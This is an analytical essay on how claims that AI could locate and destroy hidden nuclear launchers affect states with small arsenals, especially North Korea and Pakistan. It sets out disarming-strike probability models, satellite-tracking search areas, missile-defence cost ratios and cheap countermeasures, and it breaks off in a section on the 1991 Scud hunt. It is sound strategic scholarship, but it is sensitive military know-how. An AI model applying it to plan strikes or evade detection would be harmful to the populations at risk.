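# Why Small Nuclear Arsenals Are More Sensitive to Claims That AI Could Disarm Them

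## What a disarming strike requires, and why small arsenals are easier to disarm

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with nuclear weapons, and an enemy who believes it can do this has little reason to strike first. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. Some counterforce plans aim only for damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible, once nuclear war has begun or looks imminent, so that fewer land on the attacker's own soil. A disarming strike aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons at all.

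Some writers and officials now say that advanced AI could make disarming strikes practical, by finding hidden weapons before anyone fires them. Right or wrong, the claim bears on some nuclear states far more than on others, and much of the reason is plain numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), gives these estimates of warheads for January 2026:

| State | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
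|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| Britain | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |

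The figures are rough. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, build them from the forces that observers can see and from the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that each state has probably made, and they warn that governments are disclosing less than they used to. Still, no plausible error closes the gap between Russia's 4,400 usable warheads and North Korea's 60. From here on, "small arsenal" means the forces of North Korea, Pakistan, Britain and France, each with fewer than about 300 usable warheads. (India and Israel are under that line too, but India enters the argument mainly as a state that might attack Pakistan's weapons.)

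### Three ways to stop retaliation

A victim can hit back only if some of its weapons survive, an order to fire reaches the people who hold them, and the missiles or aircraft get past the attacker's defences. An attacker can try to prevent all three at once, and partial success at one makes the next easier to prevent.

Destroying the weapons is the hardest part of a disarming strike. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Daryl Press (2023) attributes this to physical facts: nuclear weapons are small and so easy to hide, each one does enormous damage, and missile defences let some missiles through. Destroying most of an enemy's tanks can be enough, but an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, because a handful of survivors could be a catastrophe for the side that struck first.

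An attacker may need far fewer weapons to stop a launch order than to destroy the arsenal. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders, or cuts the communications, needed to order nuclear use. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (NC3 means nuclear command, control and communications), estimated that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets connected with its missiles, submarines and bombers. Poorer nuclear states have less money for spare or mobile command posts. The attacker does not have to disable the system permanently, since delaying a warning, a decision or a message may give other weapons enough time to reach the launchers.

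The last step in a disarming strike is intercepting the missiles that survive it, and this is where a small force is at the greatest disadvantage. A defence that would be hopeless against hundreds of missiles may cope with two or three. Press argues that better radars, and the ability to fire, check the result and fire again, are giving missile defences their first real chance of stopping the few weapons that survive a strike. Pimpale adds in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-aided defences would let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

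### Hardening, hiding and numbers

Governments have three standard protections against a disarming strike. They put weapons in reinforced silos and bunkers (hardening), they move and hide them (concealment), and they build more than an attacker can deal with. These measures are meant to increase survivability, the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to order their use, remain after an attack. In 2017 Press and Keir Lieber published "The New Era of Counterforce", which most later writers on the subject argue with, and summarised it in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They argue that improved accuracy has made hardening largely ineffective, that remote sensing is making concealment less effective, and that cuts after the Cold War left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

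There is strong evidence that hardening protects silos less than it once did. By one estimate, a single warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. Press also estimates that the chance of two land-based Minuteman III warheads destroying a Russian silo rose from roughly 79% in 1985 to 96% now, as the typical miss shrank from 183 metres to about 120. Snyder (2024) finds that gains in missile accuracy are still reducing survivability.

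Greater accuracy also reduces the yield an attacker needs. The destructive radius of a nuclear explosion grows only with the cube root of its yield, so an attacker who halves the miss distance can destroy the same target with a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Smaller warheads can burst in the air and still destroy a hard target, with little or no fallout, and conventional weapons are becoming good enough for some targets. Attackers can also now send three or more warheads at one silo. The risk that one explosion would destroy the next incoming warhead used to limit them to two. Take a force of 200 silos, Lieber and Press's example of a large arsenal that a plausible strike could now eliminate, and suppose each warhead independently has a 90% chance of destroying its silo. Two warheads per silo give the attacker about a 13% chance of destroying every silo, while three give about an 82% chance.

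Small arsenals, however, depend on aircraft, submarines and mobile launchers (trucks, tracked vehicles or trains that carry a missile, raise it and fire it) rather than silos. Christopher Clary, writing on survivability in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), counts only the United States, Russia and China as relying on silos for any part of their forces. Better accuracy still threatens the bunkers and storage sites where small arsenals sit in peacetime. Once the weapons leave those sites, their survival depends on staying hidden.

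Extra warheads do little good against a weapon the attacker can't find. The chance of destroying a mobile launcher is the chance of locating it in time multiplied by the chance of hitting it once located. An attacker that can locate 95 of 100 launchers can't expect to destroy more than 95% of them, even with perfect missiles. Claims about AI are mostly about the chance of locating launchers. In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press already pointed to radar satellites, drones, unattended ground sensors, continuous surveillance in place of snapshots, and much faster processing. They granted that finding mobile forces remained a major challenge but insisted that it was getting easier. Strong states, they argued, should manage to keep their forces safe, while weaker states with smaller arsenals would struggle.

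### The arithmetic of a small force

A simple model shows how much size matters. Suppose a state has N launchers, and the attacker destroys each of them with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that none survives is

$$p^N$$

Now give the attacker a missile defence that stops a share d of whatever the survivors fire, one missile per launcher. A given launcher lands a missile only if it survives and its missile gets through, so the chance that nothing arrives is

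$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-d)\right]^N$$

The table shows this calculation for 20 and 300 launchers, with d set at 75%. The numbers are illustrative, because 75% is a round number and nobody outside a few governments, and perhaps nobody inside them, has a good estimate of p for any real force.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | 20 launchers, no defence | 300 launchers, no defence | 20 launchers, with defence | 300 launchers, with defence |
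|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | near 0 | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 36% | near 0 | 78% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 5% | 95% | 47% |

*Chance that the attacker suffers no retaliation at all.*

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, an average of one launcher survives in a force of 20, and fifteen survive in a force of 300. An attacker without any defence who wants a 90% chance of destroying every launcher needs about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one in the smaller force, and about 99.965% in the larger.

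How quickly the chance of a successful disarming strike rises with p matters as much as the chance itself. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a difference that no outside observer could check, the chance of disarming the 20-launcher force jumps from 36% to 82%, while the chance for the 300-launcher force rises from almost nothing to 5%. A government with 20 launchers therefore has to care whether its enemy's sensors are good or very good, and even a report of a slight improvement gives it reason to question whether it still has a deterrent. A government with 300 launchers can dismiss the same report, but it too becomes vulnerable if p rises far enough. At p = 0.999, the chance of losing all 300 launchers is 74%.

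Missile defence lowers the value of p an attacker needs to disarm an arsenal of any size, and for a small arsenal the value needed is more plausible. With p at 0.95, the assumed defence more than doubles the attacker's chance of success against 20 launchers, from 36% to 78%, while the chance against 300 is still only 2%. The model probably overstates how well the defence would work against the larger force, since it assumes interceptors stop the same share of fifteen missiles as of one, and real interceptors run out. The formula also leaves out a further disadvantage for the small force. As Press observed in the 2019 essay, the surviving forces may need to coordinate their fire to get past alerted defences, which is hard for a state whose communications have just been bombed.

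### Where the model misleads

The formula assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently, but real failures are correlated. If every launcher depends on one communications link for its launch order, an attacker who cuts that link can stop 300 launchers as easily as 20. If the chance of that is 10%, the chance of no retaliation is at least 10%, however many launchers the victim builds. Adding launchers protects a force only to the extent that its parts can fail separately, so large arsenals may be less secure than the table suggests. Small arsenals are also exposed to this problem, because their command systems tend to have few backups.

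Clumping also hurts the attacker, because one deceived sensor or one wrong assumption about where launchers go in a crisis can save a whole group of them. If there is a one-in-five chance that decoys have fooled the attacker completely, the chance of full success cannot exceed 80%, however good the missiles are. Clary recalls NATO's air war against Serbia in 1999, when Serbian troops made radar decoys out of the linings of milk cartons. NATO first believed it had destroyed 150 Serbian tanks, then 110, then 93. A former NATO staff officer later thought the true number might be as low as twelve. A similar error in a disarming strike could leave the defender with enough nuclear launchers to retaliate.

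The difficulty of a disarming strike also depends on more than the number of warheads. A warhead in a storeroom cannot be used to retaliate without a launcher, and SIPRI lists none of Pakistan's or North Korea's warheads as deployed. Until the weapons are moved out, a few storage sites may hold much of the force, so N is the number of sites. Once they are moved out, a single launcher may carry several warheads, and a missile submarine is one target with a dozen or more missiles aboard. If one target in twenty survives, it may therefore carry much more than a twentieth of the force's warheads.

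The attacker's confidence in its estimates also matters. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1958, in a passage that Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda quote in their chapter of Narang and Sagan, that deterrence depends on the size to which the enemy thinks he can reduce a force by surprise attack, and on his confidence in that prediction. Suppose advisers tell a president that p, the chance of destroying any one launcher, is about 0.95 but could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.99. Against 20 launchers, the chance of complete success is then between 4% and 82%. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Rafael Loss (2019) argues that a disarming strike requires certainty because one working warhead could do unacceptable damage, so AI that improves the odds without supplying certainty helps the attacker only marginally.

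The victim does not know p either, because it cannot inspect the attacker's sensors. If it underrates them, it stands to lose its deterrent. Uncertainty that ought to restrain an attacker can therefore frighten a victim, and both may be reasoning sensibly.

### Whether a few survivors are enough

Kenneth Waltz, McGeorge Bundy, Richard Ned Lebow and others think this worry is overdone. They hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because hardly any government would accept even a small chance of terrible retaliation. Avery Goldstein argues that retaliation only has to be possible, not likely. This position is often called minimum deterrence. On this view, the figure that matters in the table above is the chance that at least one launcher survives. For a force of 20 launchers facing no defence, that chance is 64% at p = 0.95 and still 18% at p = 0.99.

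There is some historical support for minimum deterrence, the idea that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. During the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union had perhaps 200 warheads for every Chinese one, and China had almost no way to deliver its own to Moscow. Soviet officials sounded out others about a strike on China's nuclear forces but no strike came, although Clary acknowledges that the record does not settle why. He also calculates that the median nuclear state went sixteen years between its first explosive device and its first delivery system that was mobile, at sea or in a silo, and no state was disarmed during those gaps. Lewis and Panda find that the newer nuclear states have behaved, at least at first, as if they believed in minimum deterrence. India, Pakistan and North Korea all initially settled for retaliation that was merely possible.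 All three have since kept building, which suggests that states do not hold this belief for long.

An opposing tradition goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in 1958 that the balance of terror was delicate and that a state had to work hard and spend heavily to be sure it could strike back. Press gives the modern version, that deterrence has to hold at the worst moment, against an enemy who may be enraged or desperate. Press also notes that nearly every nuclear-armed government has rejected the optimists' view when planning its own forces. China was the exception for decades but no longer is.

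The disagreement is largely about what an attacker expects to happen if it waits. If a leader expects peace, waiting carries no risk, so he won't accept an 18% risk of losing a city by striking. But if he is convinced that the enemy is about to launch, the same 18% risk has to be weighed against being hit by the whole arsenal. Loss, who thinks certainty is unattainable, concedes that a strike that is only good enough may look warranted at such a moment. Minimum deterrence is a persuasive theory in ordinary times, but the owners of small arsenals know that their weapons must also survive crises, when the threshold for attacking them drops.

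### Clary on hiding, and what it costs

Clary accepts that accuracy has eroded hardening, but he describes the strain on concealment as modest. His first reason is that an attacker who finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it. Borrowing a method from a 2001 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he supposes that a launcher stays put for four minutes after an attacking aircraft learns its position. A jet can fly about 60 kilometres in that time, so each aircraft on patrol can cover about 11,000 square kilometres. Covering North Korea would take eleven aircraft in the air and another thirty-three in transit or on the ground, which the United States could manage. Covering Pakistan would take eighty in the air and another 240 in transit or on the ground, nearly half of India's ground-attack aircraft. A large territory therefore protects a small arsenal much as additional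 weapons would, and North Korea has little territory and few weapons.

His second reason is false alarms. RAND assumed that software could recognise 80% of moving launchers, but would also mistake 20% of moving trucks and 5% of moving cars for launchers. Clary applied those rates to China's vehicle registrations and an assumed 100 launchers, ten of them moving. The software would find eight launchers, but would also flag more than 1.4 million other vehicles, or about 180,000 false targets for each true one. The RAND rates are notional and old, and one would expect AI to improve recognition. But even when Clary cut the error rate to one vehicle in 10,000, there were still on the order of a hundred false targets for every launcher, because launchers are so rare among other traffic. This protection too is weaker where there is less traffic. Clary thinks the search would be easier in North Korea,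 though perhaps still impossible, with Pakistan somewhere in between.

An attacker also has to know that its list of targets is complete, and no sensor can confirm that it hasn't missed a launcher. When the fighting stopped in the 1991 Gulf War, US planners had found only eight of Iraq's twenty-one nuclear-related sites. Clary concludes that leaders in a crisis would never be sure enough to attempt a disarming strike. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?* (mutual assured destruction), introduces recent studies which similarly suggest that American prospects for damage limitation against other great powers are poor and declining. The debate Glaser describes is about major powers, however, and a force of 20 launchers in a small country is an easier target than anything Russia or China fields.

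Clary believes deterrence will hold, but he still expects weaker states to react, because the danger to their weapons does grow in peacetime and early in a crisis, before the weapons have been moved. He thinks they will likely build somewhat more warheads and many more places to keep them, hold the weapons at higher readiness, and rely more on mobility than on hardened shelters. They will also likely plan to move weapons quickly from known bases to many scattered or hidden places. Some may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Because hiding weapons costs much less than finding them, Clary suggests that the attacker may have to work harder than the target in this competition.

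Adding storage sites and dispersing weapons costs little money but creates other risks. More sites give thieves or insiders more places to get at a warhead, and dispersal puts live weapons on public roads and unfamiliar airfields. Dispersal can also look like preparation for an attack, which may tempt a nervous enemy to strike before the launchers leave their sheds. In the same volume, Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver describe the "always/never dilemma" that every nuclear command faces, which is that weapons should always fire when the leadership orders it and never otherwise. Fear of decapitation pushes a government towards "always", and one way to get there is predelegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to fire nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Predelegation makes retaliation harder to stop, but it also makes an unwanted launch easier. Some states have even fewer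 options. Missiles fly between India and Pakistan so quickly that launch on warning may not leave time for anyone to decide, so a Pakistani government that doubted its weapons would survive would have to rely on moving them early or trusting more officers to fire them.

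## The claim that AI could find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

Moving and scattering weapons protects a small arsenal only as long as its enemy can't find and hit nearly all of them. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that AI could give one country that ability by the mid-2030s. His paper is the most complete current version of the claim. He thinks the obstacle to a disarming strike has been the cost of the equipment, not any law of physics, and that AI could make the equipment cheap.

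He counts six things an attacker would have to do at once: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, shoot down any surviving missiles, and overcome the nuclear taboo, leaders' deep reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

### From cheaper engineering to a disarming strike

Pimpale expects AI agents to take over most engineering design, analysis and systems integration, so that one engineer can do the work of many. Aerospace firms would make most of what an attacker needs, and much of their work happens at desks. Two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, report spending 28% to 48% of their total on research and development, and another 21% to 22% on administration, legal work and sales. Parts are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can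 cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment costs even more because it requires paperwork and security-cleared staff, and Pimpale thinks AI could do much of that work too.

Cheaper engineering would make it affordable to watch the whole Earth with synthetic aperture radar satellites, which build detailed images from the echoes they collect as they move and work at night and through cloud. In Pimpale's scenario, a large constellation would find mobile launchers and, under some conditions, the wakes of submarines. He also expects missiles to become accurate enough to use very small warheads, and estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Submarines firing on flattened trajectories could hit targets 2,000 kilometres away in about ten minutes, leaving the victim little time to confirm the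 attack and order retaliation.

The attacker would still need interceptors for the missiles it failed to destroy. Pimpale's argument here relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can overwhelm the side building interceptors at a much lower cost. But if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the state with weaker AI still paid $1 million per missile, each missile that state added would cost ten times as much as the interceptor used to stop it.

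Pimpale's longer paper, which section 1 drew on, sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. It estimates that turning a sufficient lead into a working capability would take two to five years. It omits the smaller nuclear states to save space, remarking that largely the same tactics would apply to them and that none has a strong AI industry.

### How much cheaper, and for whom

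The least doubtful step is that AI will do a great deal of aerospace desk work. A tenfold fall in cost is harder to derive from Pimpale's own figures. If AI did all the research, development and administration at the two launch companies for free, they would still have to build and launch rockets, which accounts for the other 31% to 51% of their spending. Total costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a tenth, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Mass production might achieve that, but it depends on factories, materials and test sites as well as on AI. Pimpale grants that progress would at some point depend on how fast people could run physical experiments.

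But against a small arsenal, the attacker may not need a tenfold fall. North Korea and Pakistan don't rely on silos, and they lack early-warning satellites and a mature fleet of missile submarines, so an attacker would have fewer of Pimpale's six tasks to do. The cost-exchange ratio also gives a very poor state little protection. If twenty missiles survived a strike and the attacker fired ten interceptors at each, at $10 million apiece, the interceptors would cost $2 billion. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, 2025), which argues against claims like Pimpale's, puts the American economy at almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. A country that much richer can easily spend ten dollars to cancel each dollar its enemy spends. India's economy is only about ten times the size of Pakistan's, so the ratio still matters in South Asia.

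Small forces can get through missile defences mainly because the defences work badly. Pimpale calls current American defences grossly inadequate, with only 44 interceptors that each have about a 55% chance of hitting their target. They are plainly inadequate against Russia, but if three North Korean missiles survived a strike and flew towards the United States, the defence could fire fourteen interceptors at each, and would almost certainly stop all three if misses were independent. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool the rest. The 44 interceptors also would not protect South Korea or Japan, which North Korea can reach with shorter-range missiles.

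Adding interceptors in orbit would be expensive. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study of the planned US missile shield, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that an orbital layer would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. It would initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the owner would have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Pimpale, in the longer paper, imagines about 100,000 of them. Stein, Lewis and Lair judge that Russia and China could easily counter such a system, which leaves open whether a poorer state could. Winter-Levy made a similar distinction in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the United States was discussing a defence costing around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, which might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but certainly not Russia's.

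### Tracking a launcher from orbit

In a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas MacDonald (2021) designed constellations of radar satellites and simulated how well they would detect mobile launchers. He then modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about where each launcher had gone, and how many weapons it would need to cover the possible positions. He based the target forces on real ones, belonging to an equal of the attacker and to a weaker state. He estimated that tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

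A much simpler calculation shows why the attacker needs so many. A launcher that moves at speed v can travel a distance vt in the time t after a satellite last saw it, so it may be anywhere in a circle of area

$$A=\pi (vt)^2$$

Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The table gives the area to be covered and the smallest number of warheads that could cover it.

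| Time from last sighting to impact | Launcher moving at 40 km/h | Launcher moving at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,257 km², 45 warheads | 5,027 km², 178 warheads |
| 10 minutes | 140 km², 5 warheads | 559 km², 20 warheads |
| 5 minutes | 35 km², 2 warheads | 140 km², 5 warheads |

*Illustrative figures for a single launcher, with no allowance for overlapping blasts.*

Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real search areas would be smaller. The squared term still explains the interest in AI, because software that cuts the delay from thirty minutes to five cuts the area by a factor of 36. Driving faster is a good response, since doubling the speed makes the area four times as large. The delay includes the flight time of the attacker's missile. Even Pimpale's fast submarine missiles take about ten minutes to cover 2,000 kilometres, so a five-minute delay would require closer weapons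 or ones that can receive new coordinates in flight. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the same objection and adds that passing the sighting on to a weapon takes time.

A small force is also more vulnerable by this calculation. At 45 warheads per launcher, an attacker would need 900 warheads, about half the number the United States has deployed, to cover 20 launchers. To cover 300 launchers, it would need 13,500, more than all the nuclear states own together. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similar conclusion about China's mobile DF-31 missiles when China's arsenal was much smaller. He doubted that a proposed American radar system could keep track of them if China took simple countermeasures, but he thought the United States had so many warheads that the missiles' survival still wasn't guaranteed.

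An attacker using a barrage, however, could no longer expect to cause few deaths. Twenty of the larger circles in the first column would cover about 25,000 square kilometres, a fifth of North Korea. Small warheads are useful only to an attacker that knows almost exactly where each launcher is.

MacDonald's thesis found that radar tracking was vulnerable to several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and he concluded that such tracking was unlikely to upset the nuclear balance. In a Stanford talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. He argued that other scholars had assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. In his view, mobile missiles could survive today if crews changed a few simple habits, and technical countermeasures, some already in service, could protect them into the near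 future.

These findings complicate Pimpale's claim. A tenfold price cut would bring MacDonald's constellation down to tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could easily afford, but it would not help radar satellites see through tunnel roofs. For Pimpale to be right, AI has to defeat hiding as well as lower prices. He accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but he expects the side with better AI to find answers to them faster than the defender can invent new ones. This forecast is much less certain than his forecast about engineering costs because it depends on how both sides adapt to each other.

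His other answer is that the attacker might not have to search at all. He considers the most feasible attack to be a surprise one in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at known bases. Netting and fast driving don't protect a launcher parked in its garrison. A state with 20 launchers that took this threat seriously would have to keep some of them dispersed and hidden at all times, which would risk theft, accidents and alarm.

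### Which replies a poor state can afford

Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani directed technology and national security policy at the White House. They accept that AI could search satellite images, intercepted signals and drone video far faster than human analysts can, which would shrink the area an attacker has to search. They doubt that it could ever make a disarming strike safe to try, because the target can respond at every stage. But their examples are mostly Russia and China, and their argument depends partly on the size of those countries. A poor state may not be able to take all the same countermeasures.

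Several countermeasures cost little. Crews can park under bridges and in tunnels, or put netting over stretches of road so that satellite images don't show which stretch hides a launcher. They can also transmit less and move in short bursts when the enemy's satellites aren't overhead. Lalwani also mentions moving at night or under thick cloud, which helps against cameras but not against radar. Decoys are especially good value for a small force. If a state with 20 launchers builds 80 convincing dummies, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to hit 100 targets. The United States has enough weapons to do that, but India would find it much harder because it has about 190 warheads and would also have to hit Pakistan's bases and airfields.

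Some of the cheap measures create new dangers. Winter-Levy points out that faster launchers have more accidents. Radio silence makes crews harder to find but also harder to command, which gives a government a reason to let them fire without a further order.

Most small nuclear states would find it hard to attack satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, while North Korea and Pakistan have not. A state with a handful of anti-satellite missiles could open only short gaps in the coverage of a constellation of 50 or more satellites, and it would have to do so before the attack came, which would look like the start of a war. Jamming a satellite's radar from the ground is cheaper and less provocative. Most small nuclear states also could not build large fleets of launchers, since each launcher needs a missile, a trained crew, shelters and eventually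 a warhead. Pimpale thinks a build-up would work only until the attacker's cheaper production caught up. He also suggests that the lagging side could slow the leader's AI programme by sabotage or negotiate limits. A poor state has little to offer in negotiations, and he doubts that even a great power could persuade the leader to give up its advantage.

AI may also help the side hiding its nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could preserve deterrence by making military deception more effective. A defender might use it to design better decoys or to feed false information into channels that the enemy monitors. The defender doesn't need the best AI to do this, but it does need some idea of what the enemy's software looks for, which a poor state may not have.

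An attacker can never rehearse the whole strike, which protects the defender without any effort on its part. The attacker can test a sensor or an interceptor, but it can't practise destroying every launcher and cutting every command link at once. Winter-Levy gives the example of malware written to disable a nuclear command network. The attacker can't try it on the real network, because if the victim noticed, it might conclude that a strike had begun. A simulated network is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an adviser who said that an AI system knew where all of China's weapons were.

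The same question about North Korea would be less absurd, though the answer might still be no. An attacker could quietly practise tracking 20 launchers for months and check its results whenever they returned to base, but it could not find out how well it could track them once the crews knew a war was coming.

### Acting on a claim that no one can check

The defender has a similar problem, because it can't test whether its decoys still fool anyone. Suppose the United States learned to extract launcher positions from images and signals it already collects. Winter-Levy observes that other governments might not know this had happened, though they would notice a new missile shield or a large network of ocean sensors. North Korea and Pakistan have few satellites of their own to show how their launchers look from above, and few AI researchers who could judge whether a reported breakthrough is plausible.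 A government in that position may have to decide how to respond to a claim long before it can tell whether the claim is true.

The price of a mistake pushes it towards believing. If it wrongly accepts the claim, it spends money on precautions it didn't need. If it wrongly dismisses the claim, it may lose its whole deterrent. But precautions can also start a war, and that complicates the choice. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, a the probability that an enemy with the capability would use it, and r the extra probability of an unwanted nuclear war that the precaution brings. If both outcomes are equally bad and the precaution works perfectly, it is worth taking only when

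$$qa>r$$

If q is 10% and a is 5%, the danger to be avoided is 0.5%. Netting and decoys add almost nothing to r, so a government should use them even if it thinks the claim is very unlikely. Predelegation is harder to justify, because the chance that an officer fires by mistake in some future crisis could easily exceed 0.5%.

Frightened leaders may not weigh the two sides that way. An enemy that can disarm a state can also threaten to do so, and may get what it wants without firing, so the chance that it would exploit the capability is higher than the chance that it would attack. A ruler who expects a disarming strike to kill him may also see an accidental war as the lesser danger.

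Pimpale and his critics agree that expectations about AI could change nuclear policy. Pimpale expects the prospect of AI-aided attack to do so before anyone has built the equipment, by giving threatened states reasons to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will survive, but they still expect governments that overestimate AI to build more warheads, put more of them on mobile launchers and give the crews more authority to fire. They say such steps would be especially dangerous in India and Pakistan, which have fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons.

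Horowitz reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. New inventions often go through a period of hype, when people think they work better than they do, and sometimes later through a "trust gap", when people think they work worse. He argues that these perceptions drive how governments behave. He also expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take greater risks with AI in their own nuclear systems, for instance by automating early warning. But he notes that armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them, and he acknowledges that there is almost no evidence yet to settle the matter. The argument that a claim alone could change a small nuclear state's behaviour is therefore a plausible deduction from incentives.

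Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer came closest to comparing states by arsenal size in a June 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. They looked at AI in surveillance systems, precise conventional missiles and other non-nuclear forces that could also be used against nuclear weapons. A government that believes these systems are making its nuclear forces vulnerable may feel pressure in a crisis to fire first while it still can. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but say the smaller forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. They add that even with good AI, an attacker would still need a great deal of ordinary military power to destroy hardened and scattered targets.

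In 2024 Russia changed its doctrine on when it might use nuclear weapons, listing attacks by drones alongside those by aircraft and missiles. Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Even the country with the world's largest arsenal reacts to new threats, but Russia was responding to real attacks during a war. It is less clear whether a small nuclear state would do as much in response to a forecast.

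### Reasons to discount a boast

A government that hears of an AI breakthrough has good reason to be sceptical. Companies that sell AI and missile defences benefit when people think their products are powerful, and a state may exaggerate its capabilities to frighten its rivals. Past promises have also gone unfulfilled. In the 1980s the United States planned a large fleet of orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles, the model for Pimpale's proposed shield, but abandoned it because of the cost.

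Who makes a claim still affects how a foreign government hears it. Perry World House notes that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have written that superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Hendrycks runs an AI safety organisation, Schmidt used to head Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which has worked for the American military. An intelligence officer in Pyongyang might reasonably suppose that such people have inside knowledge. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to choose their words carefully when they talk about racing to build a decisive AI weapon, because such talk can by itself set off a nuclear competition.

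A real capability also loses value once its owner announces it. Pimpale's longer paper compares an open build-up with a secret one. An open build-up might persuade the weaker side to give in without a fight, but it gives that side time to dig tunnels, build decoys and scatter its launchers. A state that actually intended to strike would do better to say nothing, and perhaps to disguise its equipment as, for example, data centres in orbit. A boast is therefore weak evidence that an attack is coming. The target can't conclude anything from silence either, since a state with no capability and a state hiding one would both stay quiet.

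The target state can check some of the facts itself. Anyone with modest equipment can track satellites, so even a poor state can count the radar satellites, work out when they pass overhead, and estimate the longest gaps in coverage. It can then move its launchers during those gaps, when there are no satellite images for the enemy's software to search. The estimate wouldn't account for stealthy drones, hidden ground sensors or spies. It also wouldn't show how well the software can find launchers in the images the enemy does have, which is the part of the claim that depends most on AI.

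## How launchers and leaders fared under attack in Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026

Outsiders can study two wars in which a much stronger air force hunted mobile launchers, even though they can't test the software. Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026 had no nuclear weapons, but both relied on truck-mounted missiles, as North Korea and Pakistan largely do, and their attackers soon controlled the air. The Iranian war also began with an attack on the country's leaders.

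### The Scud hunt

Iraq's mobile launchers fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. The American-led coalition badly wanted to stop them because missiles landing on Israel might have drawn Israel into the war and driven Arab governments out of the coalition. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, an official American study published in 1993, coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with the missiles in 43 days. Most of these strikes hit fixed launch sites, factories and suspected hiding places. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any.

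Coalition planners had expected Iraqi crews to spend about 90 minutes preparing a launch, as Soviet crews did. The Iraqis cut this to half an hour or less and kept radio silence beforehand. They hid launchers under bridges and in culverts, fired mostly at night, and drove off soon afterwards. Patrolling aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they could make out the target well enough to drop bombs in only eight of those cases. Many of the targets pilots hit were decoys, or tanker trucks that looked like launchers on radar and infrared.

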